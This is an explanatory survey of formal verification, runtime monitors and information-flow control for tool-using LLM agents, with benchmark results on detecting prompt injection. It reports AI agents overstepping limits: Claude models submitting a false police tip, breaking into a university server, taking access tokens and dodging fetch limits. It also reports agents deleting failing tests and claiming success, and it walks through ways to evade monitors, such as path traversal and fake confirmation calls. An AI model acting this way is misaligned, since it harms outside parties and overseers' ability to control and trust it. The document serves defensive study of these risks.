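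MENTOR relies more heavily on language models. One model translates the manual into formulas, another writes sample traces and labels them compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. The process ends when the formulas agree with the samples or the models run out of attempts. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence of a correct translation, but not proof. If two models misread a clause in the same way, the formulas and samples would still agree.

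MENTOR also uses a language model while the agent is running, to convert the user's request and any free-text tool outputs into labels that the formulas can use. In one example, the manual allows business class only for an urgent reason, and unguarded agents often invented such a reason. MENTOR blocks these bookings because it uses the label for the user's original request, not the agent's later claim. However, if the labelling model wrongly marked the request as urgent, MENTOR could allow a ticket that the manual forbids. The rule about labels therefore holds whatever the agent does, but it enforces the manual's rule only if the labels are correct.

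Even an event that looks mechanical may depend on the agent to report it truthfully. In Agent-C's customer-service tests, the agent needs the customer's confirmation before it cancels an order. The trace shows a confirmation when the agent calls a tool named "action_confirmed". An agent could call this tool without asking the customer, then cancel the order, and the formula would still hold.

### A proof that covers every possible model

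The theorems about runtime monitors don't depend on the program being monitored, but they assume that the monitor works as described. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, set out to prove that assumption for the software around a language model. This software, which they call the containment layer, receives the model's requests and decides which take effect.

Their proof makes no assumptions about how the model chooses actions. The verifier's code represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted type, which programmers call a "havoc" value. The verifier must show that the layer behaves safely for every such value, so the proof covers a well-behaved model, a random one and one whose actions are chosen to break the rule. The opponent here is the language model, rather than the environment as in a shield's game.

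Let *A* be the set of actions that the interface accepts. When the layer is in state *s* and receives an action *a* in *A*, it produces an event *e* and moves to state *s′*. The event is an effect on the outside world, or "no effect" if the layer rejects the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) specifies which of these steps are acceptable.

The proof compares two descriptions of the layer. *M* is a simple abstract model, and *I* is a detailed model of the program. Each has its own version of the policy, Π_M and Π_I. For the payment rule, *M* could keep a list of approved invoices. If the language model requests payment of an invoice on the list, *M* produces the event "payment" and removes the invoice. Otherwise it produces "no effect". *I* would describe how the program stores approvals in a database and looks them up.

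*I* refines *M* if we can match their states and events so that:

- their starting states match;
- whenever *I* takes a step from a matching state, *M* can respond to the same action with a matching event and reach a matching state;
- if the step in *M* satisfies Π_M, the matching step in *I* satisfies Π_I.

The soundness theorem is then as follows. Suppose that *I* refines *M*, and that Π_M holds at every step of *M* for every sequence of actions from *A*. Then for every trace of *I*,

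Π_I(sₖ, aₖ, eₖ, sₖ₊₁) holds at every step k,

whatever chose the actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …

To prove this, take any language model and any trace of *I* that it could produce. The two systems start in matching states. By refinement, each step of *I* has a matching step of *M* with the same action, so we can build a complete trace of *M* one step at a time. We assumed that Π_M holds throughout every such trace, so by the last condition of refinement, Π_I holds at every step of the original trace. The proof does not depend on why the model chose any action.

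This is a theorem about a model of the program. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface and appears in the model as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. If it holds, every outside effect satisfies the policy.

### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents. The interface they verified has four types of action, and the policy has three rules: the agent may read only files in its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny checked the proofs and converted the verified code into Python. When they tested that code with both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

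Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example workflows, and Dafny accepted all the final versions. Each path took one to three seconds to check. Dafny rejects invalid proofs, so using a language model at this stage is much less risky than using one to judge calls. But Dafny can accept a valid proof of the wrong rule, and the paper gives two examples of how this might happen.

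The file rule, as stated in the proof, requires every file path to start with the name of the workspace folder. The path "/work/../private/salaries" starts with "/work", but on most systems the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves the path first, the agent could read the salary file without violating the proven rule.

Moon and Varshney report the other example themselves. In one workflow the agent was allowed to read only approved documents, but the standard template for specifications had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the language model writing the specification was given the workflow's code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be approved was then true because no calls were recorded. The specification placed no restriction on documents, yet it passed all the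 quality checks, including one confirming that deliberately damaged versions of the proof failed. When the model wasn't given the code, it recorded the documents as tool calls and the rule worked as intended. Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline needs another check to detect rules that hold only because a list is always empty.

### How independent of alignment is the guarantee?

Alignment is the extent to which a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intended. Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of alignment, which is correct for the theorem, since the proof is the same whether the model is cooperative or hostile. They also argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it depends on ordinary software that engineers can inspect.

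This second claim is less certain, because a more capable model may be better at breaking effect exclusivity. The agent could bypass the interface through a bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware, and the theorem covers none of these. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain full control of a machine. Agents have already escaped confinement, as when OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, but they note that engineers test and audit sandboxes without formally proving them secure.

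The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much each approved tool can do. If one of them runs any command the model writes, the agent can do almost anything in a single permitted call, and a proof that it used only approved tools offers very little protection. Moon and Varshney therefore want developers to give the agent a few narrow actions, which makes the guarantee stronger but the agent less flexible.

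They also exclude truthfulness and non-deception from the method, because checking them would require interpreting what the model writes. For the office agent, this exclusion weakens even the payment rule. Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve an invoice and falsely reports that the goods have arrived. The manager approves it, the agent pays, and every call satisfies the formula. The rule still guarantees that a person approved the payment, but the value of that approval depends on whether the agent told the truth. A firm could reduce the risk by having the approval page show the warehouse records directly, but many decisions have no such independent record.

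The guarantee is still valuable, because no amount of testing the model could show with the same certainty that money will never go to an unapproved account.

### What takes the place of physics?

The RSS driving rules also come with a proof that connects the rules to the harm, a collision, whereas a proof about tool calls shows only that the agent follows the rule. No formula connects "a manager approved this invoice" to "the firm has not lost money", so people have to decide which harms matter and which preconditions would prevent them.

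Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose doing this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields. It focuses on harms that arise from interactions between parts, even when each part works correctly.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It can list and change events and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob to explain why, naming the treatment in the subject line. Each tool works properly, but using them together causes the harm.

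The analysis starts with the people the agent affects and what they value, then considers how they could lose it. The analysts decide which losses are serious enough to address, and turn these into requirements and finally into rules that software can enforce:

| Step | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | A leak of private information | Late news of a change |
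| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details, with no private reasons unless the user authorises them | The agent promptly tells everyone about a change |
| Enforceable rule | No email contains data that is private to its recipient | One email to each person directly follows every change |

Under the privacy rule, an event's details must not be shared with anyone who isn't attending it. This is a clever choice, because the software can check whether Bob is attending a medical appointment without having to recognise that the appointment is sensitive. But it must also determine whether the text of an email came from the appointment's details, which requires information-flow control, the tracking of data from source to destination.

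The notification rule loses more of its intent when written as a rule on tool calls. An email to Bob that says only "Hello" would satisfy it, but Bob would not learn the new time. A template that fills in the time automatically would help, but it would remove some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four groups, according to whether the software always blocks a call, requires it, allows it without asking, or asks the user to confirm it. They want to reserve confirmation for decisions that could cause a real loss, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. The scheme also needs labels on data and tools, such as "private" or "able to write to outside systems". Tool suppliers would provide many of these labels, so a firm would have to trust the suppliers or have someone certify the labels.

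A test of the idea used Alloy, a program that searches every possible trace up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found traces that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the test used a formal model of the tools rather than a working agent and covered only the hazards that the analysts had thought to describe.

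One of Soteria's airline tasks shows how easily people can miss a hazard. The airline's policy lets customers cancel business-class reservations, but many cheaper tickets don't qualify. When a user asked an unguarded agent to cancel two reservations, the agent upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave it full marks, although He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround.

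Soteria's monitor would have stopped this run, because the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown. But the formula for eligibility requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that checked the flights, upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and then cancelled would satisfy both cancellation rules. Requiring the ticket to have been eligible when the customer first asked would close the gap.

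RSS leaves no such gap if its assumptions hold, but engineers can only estimate some of the numbers it needs. In an office, by contrast, software can read the class of a ticket or the amount of an invoice exactly, but nobody can prove that the list of rules is complete. Doshi and colleagues therefore recommend giving each agent a single, narrow task, so that people have some chance of listing what could go wrong.

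## How well do tool-call rules separate harmful runs from ordinary ones?

A monitor that enforces a rule perfectly is still of little use if ordinary work breaks the rule about as often as attacks do. The airline and retail agents had formulas based on a detailed policy for one business. A firm without such a policy might start with general rules, such as "delete nothing without approval", and would want to know how many attacks they catch and how much ordinary work they interrupt. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured both on recorded agent runs in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

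### Five rules and three sets of recordings

The study ran no agents. It used recordings that other researchers had published with their own tests:

- AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. The main comparison uses runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 6,680 of them the agent met an attack, which succeeded 1,931 times, and another 123 were ordinary runs.
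- STAC contains 483 attack chains, each made up of calls that look harmless one by one and a harmful last step.
- R-Judge contains 571 records of agents, 301 of them unsafe and 270 safe.

All five rules have the same form as the payment rule, but they name a type of action instead of a particular invoice. For destructive actions, the rule is

G (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

so an approval must come before any deletion or cancellation. The other four rules require the same for actions that switch off a protection, commit money, send data out, or change a device or setting. A script sorted the tools by the words in their names. For example, it counted a tool with "delete" in its name as destructive and a call to one with "confirm" in its name as an approval. MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal-logic formulas, then looked for violations. Two other checking programs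 found exactly the same violations in STAC, so the result is unlikely to come from a bug in MonPoly.

Every chain in STAC is an attack. In one, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the entry. The script drops the two harmless lookups and counts the third call as an approval because of the tool's name. That leaves an approval followed by a destructive action, which satisfies the rule, so the monitor misses the attack.

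The study reports two rates. Detection is the share of successful attacks in which the agent breaks at least one rule (for STAC, on the harmful last step). The benign firing rate is the share of ordinary runs in which the agent breaks at least one rule.

| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | No ordinary runs |
| AgentDojo, all four areas | 70.1% | 29.3% |
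| – banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| – Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| – workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| – travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

In banking the monitor catches nearly every attack, but it also flags four out of five ordinary runs, because a banking assistant's job is to move money. In travel it flags few ordinary runs but also misses most attacks. Overall it flags 29.3% of ordinary runs, though this estimate is rough because there were only 123 of them (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Other models gave similar results. Across the 22 sets of AgentDojo runs without a defence, the share of attacks caught ranged from 48% to 92%, and the share of ordinary runs flagged ranged from 17% to 35%.

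At these rates, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a successful attack. In 10,000 runs, the monitor would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the 9,900 ordinary runs, so a reviewer would have to check more than forty alarms for each attack found. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the general rules can't serve as a gate and suggest using them to select runs for human review.

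A gate also has to act in time. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier, and in another 18% it broke one at that call. Some of the early violations may have been unrelated to the attack, since agents often break the same rules during ordinary work.

### A rule about history with no history to read

Sorting tools by name is crude and led to mistakes in the study. The script originally treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. "Slack" contains those letters, so inviting a colleague to Slack counted as approval for everything the agent did afterwards. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the rate of false alarms on benign runs from 31.7% to 29.3%.

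But sorting tools more accurately doesn't stop the monitor from firing on ordinary runs. When the researchers classified 54 tools by hand and used those labels instead, detection of harmful runs rose to 79.9%, but the firing rate on ordinary runs also rose, to 43.9%. Both rates increased because the monitor recognised more of the risky actions, which are common in ordinary runs too.

The main cause, according to Kekatos and colleagues, is that the recordings leave out events that the rules depend on. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the condition "O approved(a)" is always false, and a rule that permits only approved deletions becomes a ban on all deletions. A simple list of risky action types would give the same verdicts without temporal logic.

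AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals to find, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. Users in STAC can send several messages. Of its 483 chains, 39 contain wording that clearly gives permission, but that wording comes before the harmful step in only three of them.

As a comparison, the researchers counted approvals in 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents instructed to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the change. So agents' logs can contain approvals, but τ-bench includes no attacks and can't be used to measure how well the rules detect attacks.

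The 29.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the rules would interrupt work at a firm that records approvals. The monitor correctly found no approval for those actions in the log, but the user's opening request may have been all the permission the agent needed. A fair test would need recordings that contain both attacks and approvals.

The three attack collections record the order of events but not their times, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent". The researchers tested this rule on logs they wrote themselves, and MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after. This confirms that the logic can express deadlines, but it doesn't measure how often deadline rules would catch an attack.

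### Where did the payee come from?

Rules that refer to earlier events are better at separating harmful runs from ordinary ones when the logs record some of those events. For example, in two AgentDojo runs, a banking agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the ordinary run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the payment goes to an account that also appears in the past transactions. In the attack, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email.

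A rule that looks only at the type of the last call has to treat the two runs alike. A rule about the payee can distinguish them:

G (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

Here *p* is the account, and known_payee(p) means that *p* appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The corresponding email rule allows messages only to people who have already appeared in a directory, a calendar entry or a similar record.

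| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any unapproved message or sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking rates are lower than before because this table counts one rule at a time. The payee rule cuts false alarms by almost half and loses about a tenth of the detections. The banking comparison includes only 25 ordinary runs, but tracking the payee also removed 75 alarms in a larger sample of 700 ordinary banking runs by many models. It could not have added any, because the new rule can fire only where the old one did.

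The gain is smaller for a firm that needs all five rules, because a run that no longer breaks the payment rule may still break another. In a combined sample of banking and workspace runs, refining both rules reduced the share of benign runs flagged from 40.8% to 32.4% and hardly changed detection of harmful runs. An honest first payment to a new supplier would still set off an alarm unless the firm had a separate way to approve new payees. The record of where a payee came from also needs protection, because the rule can be no more reliable than that record.

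### What to write down

Kekatos and colleagues propose that a log should contain twelve fields for each event. The office agent's payment of invoice 17 might look like this:

| Fields | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp, session ID | 4 May, 10:32; session 88 |
| Actor, tool, action | Office agent; bank connection; pay |
| Object, recipient | Invoice 17; the supplier's account |
| Source, trust domain | Supplier register; the firm's own records |
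| Approval ID | The manager's approval of €2,400 |
| State before, state after | Unpaid; paid |

The existing recordings usually include the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient. They lack the time, the approval, the session, the two states and the trust domain (how far the source can be trusted). Adding these would take little work, because the software that runs the agent has the information when it calls the tool. But recording approvals is useless if nobody asks the manager for them, so the working procedure has to change too.

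All twelve fields describe events outside the model. A firm can fill them in for any model it buys.

### Would knowledge of the inside have helped?

The monitor made mistakes because some events never reached the log, some rules were too coarse, and some of the harm lay in what a text meant.

If a manager's approval is missing from the record, the model's weights can't show whether it happened, because approving is something the manager does. The model's reasoning might include "the manager has approved this", but that would only show what the model had concluded. The remedy is to record the approval where it takes place.

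The payee rule shows how much a firm can improve a coarse rule by adding detail about events. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines a similar false alarm, in which a guard blocks an action because something has changed since the agent looked, although the change makes no difference. Here too, the rule lacks a detail about the world, namely whether the change matters.

Knowing how the agent works internally could help in some of the remaining cases. Suppose the agent pays a new supplier after reading both the manager's request and a suspicious email. If an engineer could establish which text led to the payment, the monitor could allow payments prompted by the request and block those prompted by the email. A firm that can't do this can still have someone confirm each new payee, though this adds some delay.

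Tool-call rules can miss harm in free text. A log can record that the agent emailed a customer without recording that the advice in the email was dangerous. This explains most of the poor result on R-Judge, whose unsafe cases mainly involve privacy leaks, misinformation and bad advice. Such cases also make up about 29% of STAC, where the monitor can catch them only by flagging the act of sending.

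To judge an agent's advice, someone has to read it and know the subject. An email recommending a fatal dose of a medicine is just as dangerous from a confused model as from a malicious one. Having a classifier or a person check the email is more direct and useful than examining the model's weights, though classifiers and people both make mistakes. The agent's internals matter when the complaint is about what it knew or intended.

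### Five things that Claude did on real websites

The attacks in these collections are staged. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which its Claude models did things on real websites that the company had not intended. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of several. For each, it is possible to write a behavioural rule that would have forbidden the act:

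| What Claude did | Rule | Could someone have written it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an invented tip through a police form | Submit no forms on live websites | Yes, easily |
| Used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server | Run no commands on a computer without its owner's permission | Yes, but it is hard to check |
| Took access tokens from a local government's property map and queried the server behind it | Use only credentials that someone has issued to the agent | Yes |
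| Took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried its database without paying the fee | The same rule on credentials | Yes |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages | Open no shortened links | Probably only by someone who had thought of this trick |

The police tip is the clearest example of a gap in a list of banned actions. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but did not ban filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model found a form for tips. It submitted one saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page,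 although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Whoever wrote those instructions was already thinking about what an agent might do on a stranger's website, and could have added forms to the list without special foresight. That ban would have blocked many ordinary web tasks, though letting Claude practise on copies of the pages would have avoided most of this problem. A ban on false statements would have interfered less with the exercise, but a monitor would have needed to understand the tip to apply it, because in a log of actions the tip looks much like a request for a newsletter.

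Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. A rule on forms would have stopped the tip regardless of Claude's intent.

The university break-in is different because a rule against it already existed but was hard to apply. The World Economic Forum's red lines had included a ban on breaking into computers since 2025. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a way into the server. To a monitor, this would have been a series of web requests, and recognising it as a break-in requires knowing what the server's owner meant visitors to do. A firm could enforce a stricter rule, such as a list of approved sites and the requests the agent may send to each. Writing that list would require studying the sites, but not how the model works.

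The credentials rule needs similar care because web pages often use their own token to load data for every visitor. A monitor has to let the page use that token but stop the agent from taking it for other purposes.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. This suggests a single general rule that an agent should stop and report whatever blocks it. Anyone could have written that rule beforehand, and it would have covered every case except the police tip. But someone would have to decide what counts as a restriction. A fee is one, but a broken link probably isn't, and an agent that stopped at every error message would finish very little. The ban on shortened links needs no such judgement, but its author has to foresee the trick. Specific rules are usually easier for software to apply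 than general ones, but harder to write in advance.

The main problem was slow detection, not poor records. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic found the police tip only on 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". A simple alarm on form submissions could have flagged the tip the same night. Rijo also notes that the company's report omits how many incidents it found and how many transcripts it searched, so outsiders can't work out how common such behaviour is.

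Anthropic has since built software that blocked all the described cases when the company tested it on them. That test measured detection on known examples, and the AgentDojo results show why the false-alarm rate matters as much. In the meantime, the company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This rule is much stricter than any in the table and is easy to enforce, but it also stops the harmless browsing that some of the evaluations were meant to test.

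### Limits that weaken on the way

Even the right rule may not reach the agent that acts. Suppose the manager tells the office agent to pay only approved invoices. The office agent passes the job to a second agent with the message "please clear the outstanding invoices", and the second agent, which never received the rule, pays them all.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. They describe five ways it can happen, with examples from teams of agents that write software:

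- A summary loses the limit. "Do not delete outside auth" (the folder with the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- Permission grows as one agent delegates to another, so that a job of reading settings turns into a job of editing them.
- Secret information slips into an internal message or a request to a tool.
- The log records a deletion but not who authorised it.
- The agents treat the limit as a cost worth paying, for example by deleting a failing test and then reporting success.

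The finished program may look fine in each case, so checking only the final answer would miss the violation. Li and colleagues measured this for private data, using 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a collection that covers healthcare, finance, law and business. They compared a filter on the final answer with checks on every message between agents and every entry in shared memory:

| Protection | Leak in the final answer | Leak between agents or in memory | Any leak |
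|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Check at every step | 2.9% | 4.6% | 5.7% |

The filter removed almost all forbidden data from the visible answer but left total exposure unchanged. The strictest checks let no forbidden data through, but they also removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain. A version that distinguished between types of data kept all the permitted information and reduced forbidden exposure to 1.7%. Like the AgentDojo study, this one replayed runs, so it can't show how the agents would have behaved after a check removed part of a message.

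The proposed remedy stores each important limit as a signed record, with a scope and an expiry date, outside the agents' conversation, so that enforcement doesn't rely on agents passing the rules along. Before any critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data out, software checks the action against the current record. An agent that delegates a task hands over a limited permission along with the message. In the office example, the bank connection would block the unapproved payments regardless of what the second agent had read.

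Li and colleagues concede that an instruction like "be careful with this data" doesn't translate into such a record, and they would leave some limits to written policy and human review. A vague limit can still drift, because it exists only in the wording that agents summarise and pass on. Their guarantee also assumes that every critical action passes through the check and that the software correctly identifies what the action will do.

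## Which behavioural rules cannot be checked from one run at a time?

The log of a run may not show whether the agent stayed within a limit, even when the limit is precise and every action is checked. For example, under the office agent's confidentiality rule, what it tells customer A must not depend on customer B's file, but the log doesn't show what the agent based A's discount on.

### Rules about sets of runs

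The payment rule needed only a set *R* of allowed traces. A hyperproperty is a collection *H* of allowed sets of traces, and the agent keeps the rule if the whole set of traces it can produce, T(π, E), belongs to *H*. For the confidentiality rule, a set is allowed if any two traces *t* and *t′* in it satisfy

same(t, t′) → told_A(t) = told_A(t′)

where same(t, t′) means that the two runs had the same inputs except for B's file. The formula refers only to what goes into the agent and what comes out.

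Often some dependence is acceptable. In the running example of *Local Allow, Global Deny*, an assistant arranges meetings. The times it offers are allowed to depend on whether its user is busy, but not on why, since the reason might be a confidential interview. Checking the rule then means comparing only runs in which the user is busy at the same times. Someone has to decide what the agent may reveal, and the paper acknowledges that this can take a lot of judgement.

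Equal treatment of job applicants has the same form if it means that two applicants who differ only in sex must get the same decision. Checking data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that organisations should collect only the data they need, also involves comparing runs. If a form asks for an exact age, being 41 rather than 42 should change the result in some case.

A single run can't break the confidentiality rule, because the rule compares runs and any run matches itself. *Local Allow, Global Deny* proves that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation, however sophisticated it is. Nine language models approved almost everything when they judged a matched pair of runs one action at a time, but they flagged the problem when they saw the two runs together.

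### What a monitor can learn from many runs

Suppose a monitor can collect any number of runs but has no other information about the agent. If the agent is deterministic, two runs can be enough to prove that it broke the confidentiality rule. No finite number of runs can prove that it complies unless they cover every possible input, because the next question from A might expose B's contract.

Other rules require every run to have a counterpart that matches it in some respect. Suppose the firm wants A never to be able to work out whether B has renewed its contract. For every run, there must be another possible run in which A hears the same things but B's renewal status is the opposite. A monitor can't tell whether this rule holds from the runs it has seen, because a missing counterpart may not have happened yet, and even if every run so far has one, the next may not.

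Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, proved that a broad class of these rules can be neither confirmed nor refuted. They consider rules of the form

for every run t there is a run t′ such that F(tᵢ, t′ᵢ) holds at every step i

where tᵢ is what happens at step *i* of run *t*, and F compares two steps. In the example, F holds if A hears the same thing at both steps and B's status differs. The monitor sees a finite number of unfinished runs. It may give a verdict only if nothing that happens later, in these runs or in new ones, could overturn it.

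The theorem is that the rule is non-monitorable exactly when F meets two conditions:

- F is not reflexive: there is some step *v* for which F(v, v) is false.
- F is serial: for every step *v* there is some step *v′* for which F(v, v′) is true.

The renewal rule meets both conditions because B's status can't differ from itself, and for any step we can describe another step with the same message and the opposite status.

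No verdict is possible because any finite collection of unfinished runs the monitor has seen can be completed in one way that satisfies the rule and another that breaks it. If we add every conceivable run, the rule holds, because F is serial and so we can build a partner for any run step by step. To break the rule, we add no new runs. We extend the observed runs to the same length, then let the same step *v* come next in all of them, choosing *v* so that F(v, v) is false. At that step no run can be a partner for any other, or for itself. The same argument applies however many more runs the monitor collects.

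If either condition fails, comparing runs is unnecessary. When F is reflexive, every run is its own partner, so the rule always holds. When F is not serial, some step has no possible partner, so any single run containing that step breaks the rule.

### Using knowledge of the program

The proof treats every set of runs as possible, including runs that the real system could never produce. Stucki and colleagues address this with gray-box monitoring, in which the monitor uses partial information about what the system can do. A verdict then has to hold only for continuations consistent with that information.

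They tried this on data minimisation, with a short program that calculates road tolls. The program takes the hour at which a car passes each of three toll stations and the number of people in the car. It charges a day rate from 9 to 17 and a lower rate at night, with a discount for three or more people. Their monitor, called minion, read these two runs:

| Hours at the three stations | People in the car | Fee |
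|---|---|---|
| 20, 22, 1 | 1 | 770 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 5 | 616 |

A monitor without access to the program can't conclude anything from these two runs. The fees differ, and the difference in hours could be part of the reason. To prove that the program collects too much, the monitor would need to establish that 20 and 2 lead to the same fee whatever the other inputs are. Minion does this by deriving formulas from the source code for the fee on each path through the program, then using a solver to look for any case in which the two hours give different fees. The solver finds none because both hours fall at night, so minion reports a violation after the second run.

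When each station reported only one standard hour for day and one for night, and one of two standard values for the number of people, minion found no violation, but its verdict was "unknown" rather than "compliant". Stucki and colleagues prove that if the range of inputs is infinite, even a gray-box monitor cannot confirm that a program minimises its data, however many runs it observes. Analysing the toll program took about 31 seconds, after which minion could find a violation among 100 random runs in under a second. Programs with loops are harder to analyse, and the programmer may have to supply extra facts about them.

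Data minimisation is still a behavioural rule, because any program that charged the same fees as the toll program would have to get the same verdict. But minion needed the code to reach that verdict, because only the code showed what the program would do in unobserved runs. Such a rule can therefore be stated without referring to how the program works, but verifying it requires knowledge that observation alone can't supply. That knowledge needn't concern goals or reasoning.

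A language model has no short source code to analyse in this way, so the partial knowledge has to come mainly from the software around it. For instance, an engineer may be able to show that no tool ever returns B's file while the agent is serving A.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that can handle some rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that...". Whoever writes the rule supplies a function that constructs the missing second run, so they must know enough to write that function.

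### Rerunning the agent with one thing changed

A firm that controls its agent can produce the second run itself. It copies the agent, disconnects the copy from the real email and bank accounts, changes B's file, and asks A's question again. If the answer changes and nothing else could have caused the change, the agent has broken the rule.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much the second run helps. In 40 settings, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, and the assistant gives either the user's own or another customer's. Language models then judge whether there was a leak. The scores below average the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies passed, so guessing gives 50%:

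| What the monitor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% |
| A real second run and a rule for comparing | 90.0% |

The imagined run matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. A monitor can't replace the missing run by reasoning about it.

Some leaks are nevertheless obvious from one transcript, as when the assistant gives a blood group as the user's delivery address. Xu proves that no monitor reading a single transcript can score more than

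½ + ½d

where *d* measures how different the transcripts of leaking and clean assistants are. It is 0 if both produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. For the blood-group kind of leak *d* is 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%, while the language models averaged only 60.9%. Telling them what to look for closed most of the gap. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the program relies on knowing how clean assistants normally answer.

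A language model's output can be random, so it may word the same answer differently each time, and treating any difference as a leak would flag nearly everything. The firm can instead compare only the discount. In Xu's tests, a narrow comparison like this caught 99.7% of leaks in the detail the user had asked for, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A broad comparison caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

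The discount itself may also vary from run to run. Suppose the agent offers a 5% discount in 50% of runs with one version of B's file and in 60% of runs with another. A single pair of runs could differ by chance, so the firm has to compare how often the agent offers the discount with each version. A standard statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 390 runs with each version. If the rates were 50% and 51%, it would need about 39,000. Xu shows that detecting a difference one-tenth the size generally takes about a hundred times as many runs.

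Reruns cover only the questions and changes that the testers try, so they can miss an agent that consults B's contract only when A mentions a competitor. The agent might also behave differently if it recognised the rerun as a test (see the next section).

### Enforcing a stricter rule on each run

A firm can enforce a substitute rule that applies to each run separately, instead of comparing runs. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and restricting where the labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

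In FIDES, a label can list who may read a piece of data. Suppose only the manager and B may read B's contract, while anyone may read the price list. If the agent reads both and then writes an email to A, the email inherits the stricter label, because nobody can tell which parts of its input the model used. The software therefore blocks the email, even if the discount in it came from the price list.

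A second kind of label marks data as trusted or untrusted, to defend against prompt injection. The underlying rule again compares two runs. If they differ only in what a stranger's email says, the agent should make the same payments in both. The enforceable substitute forbids the agent from paying anyone once untrusted text has influenced the decision.

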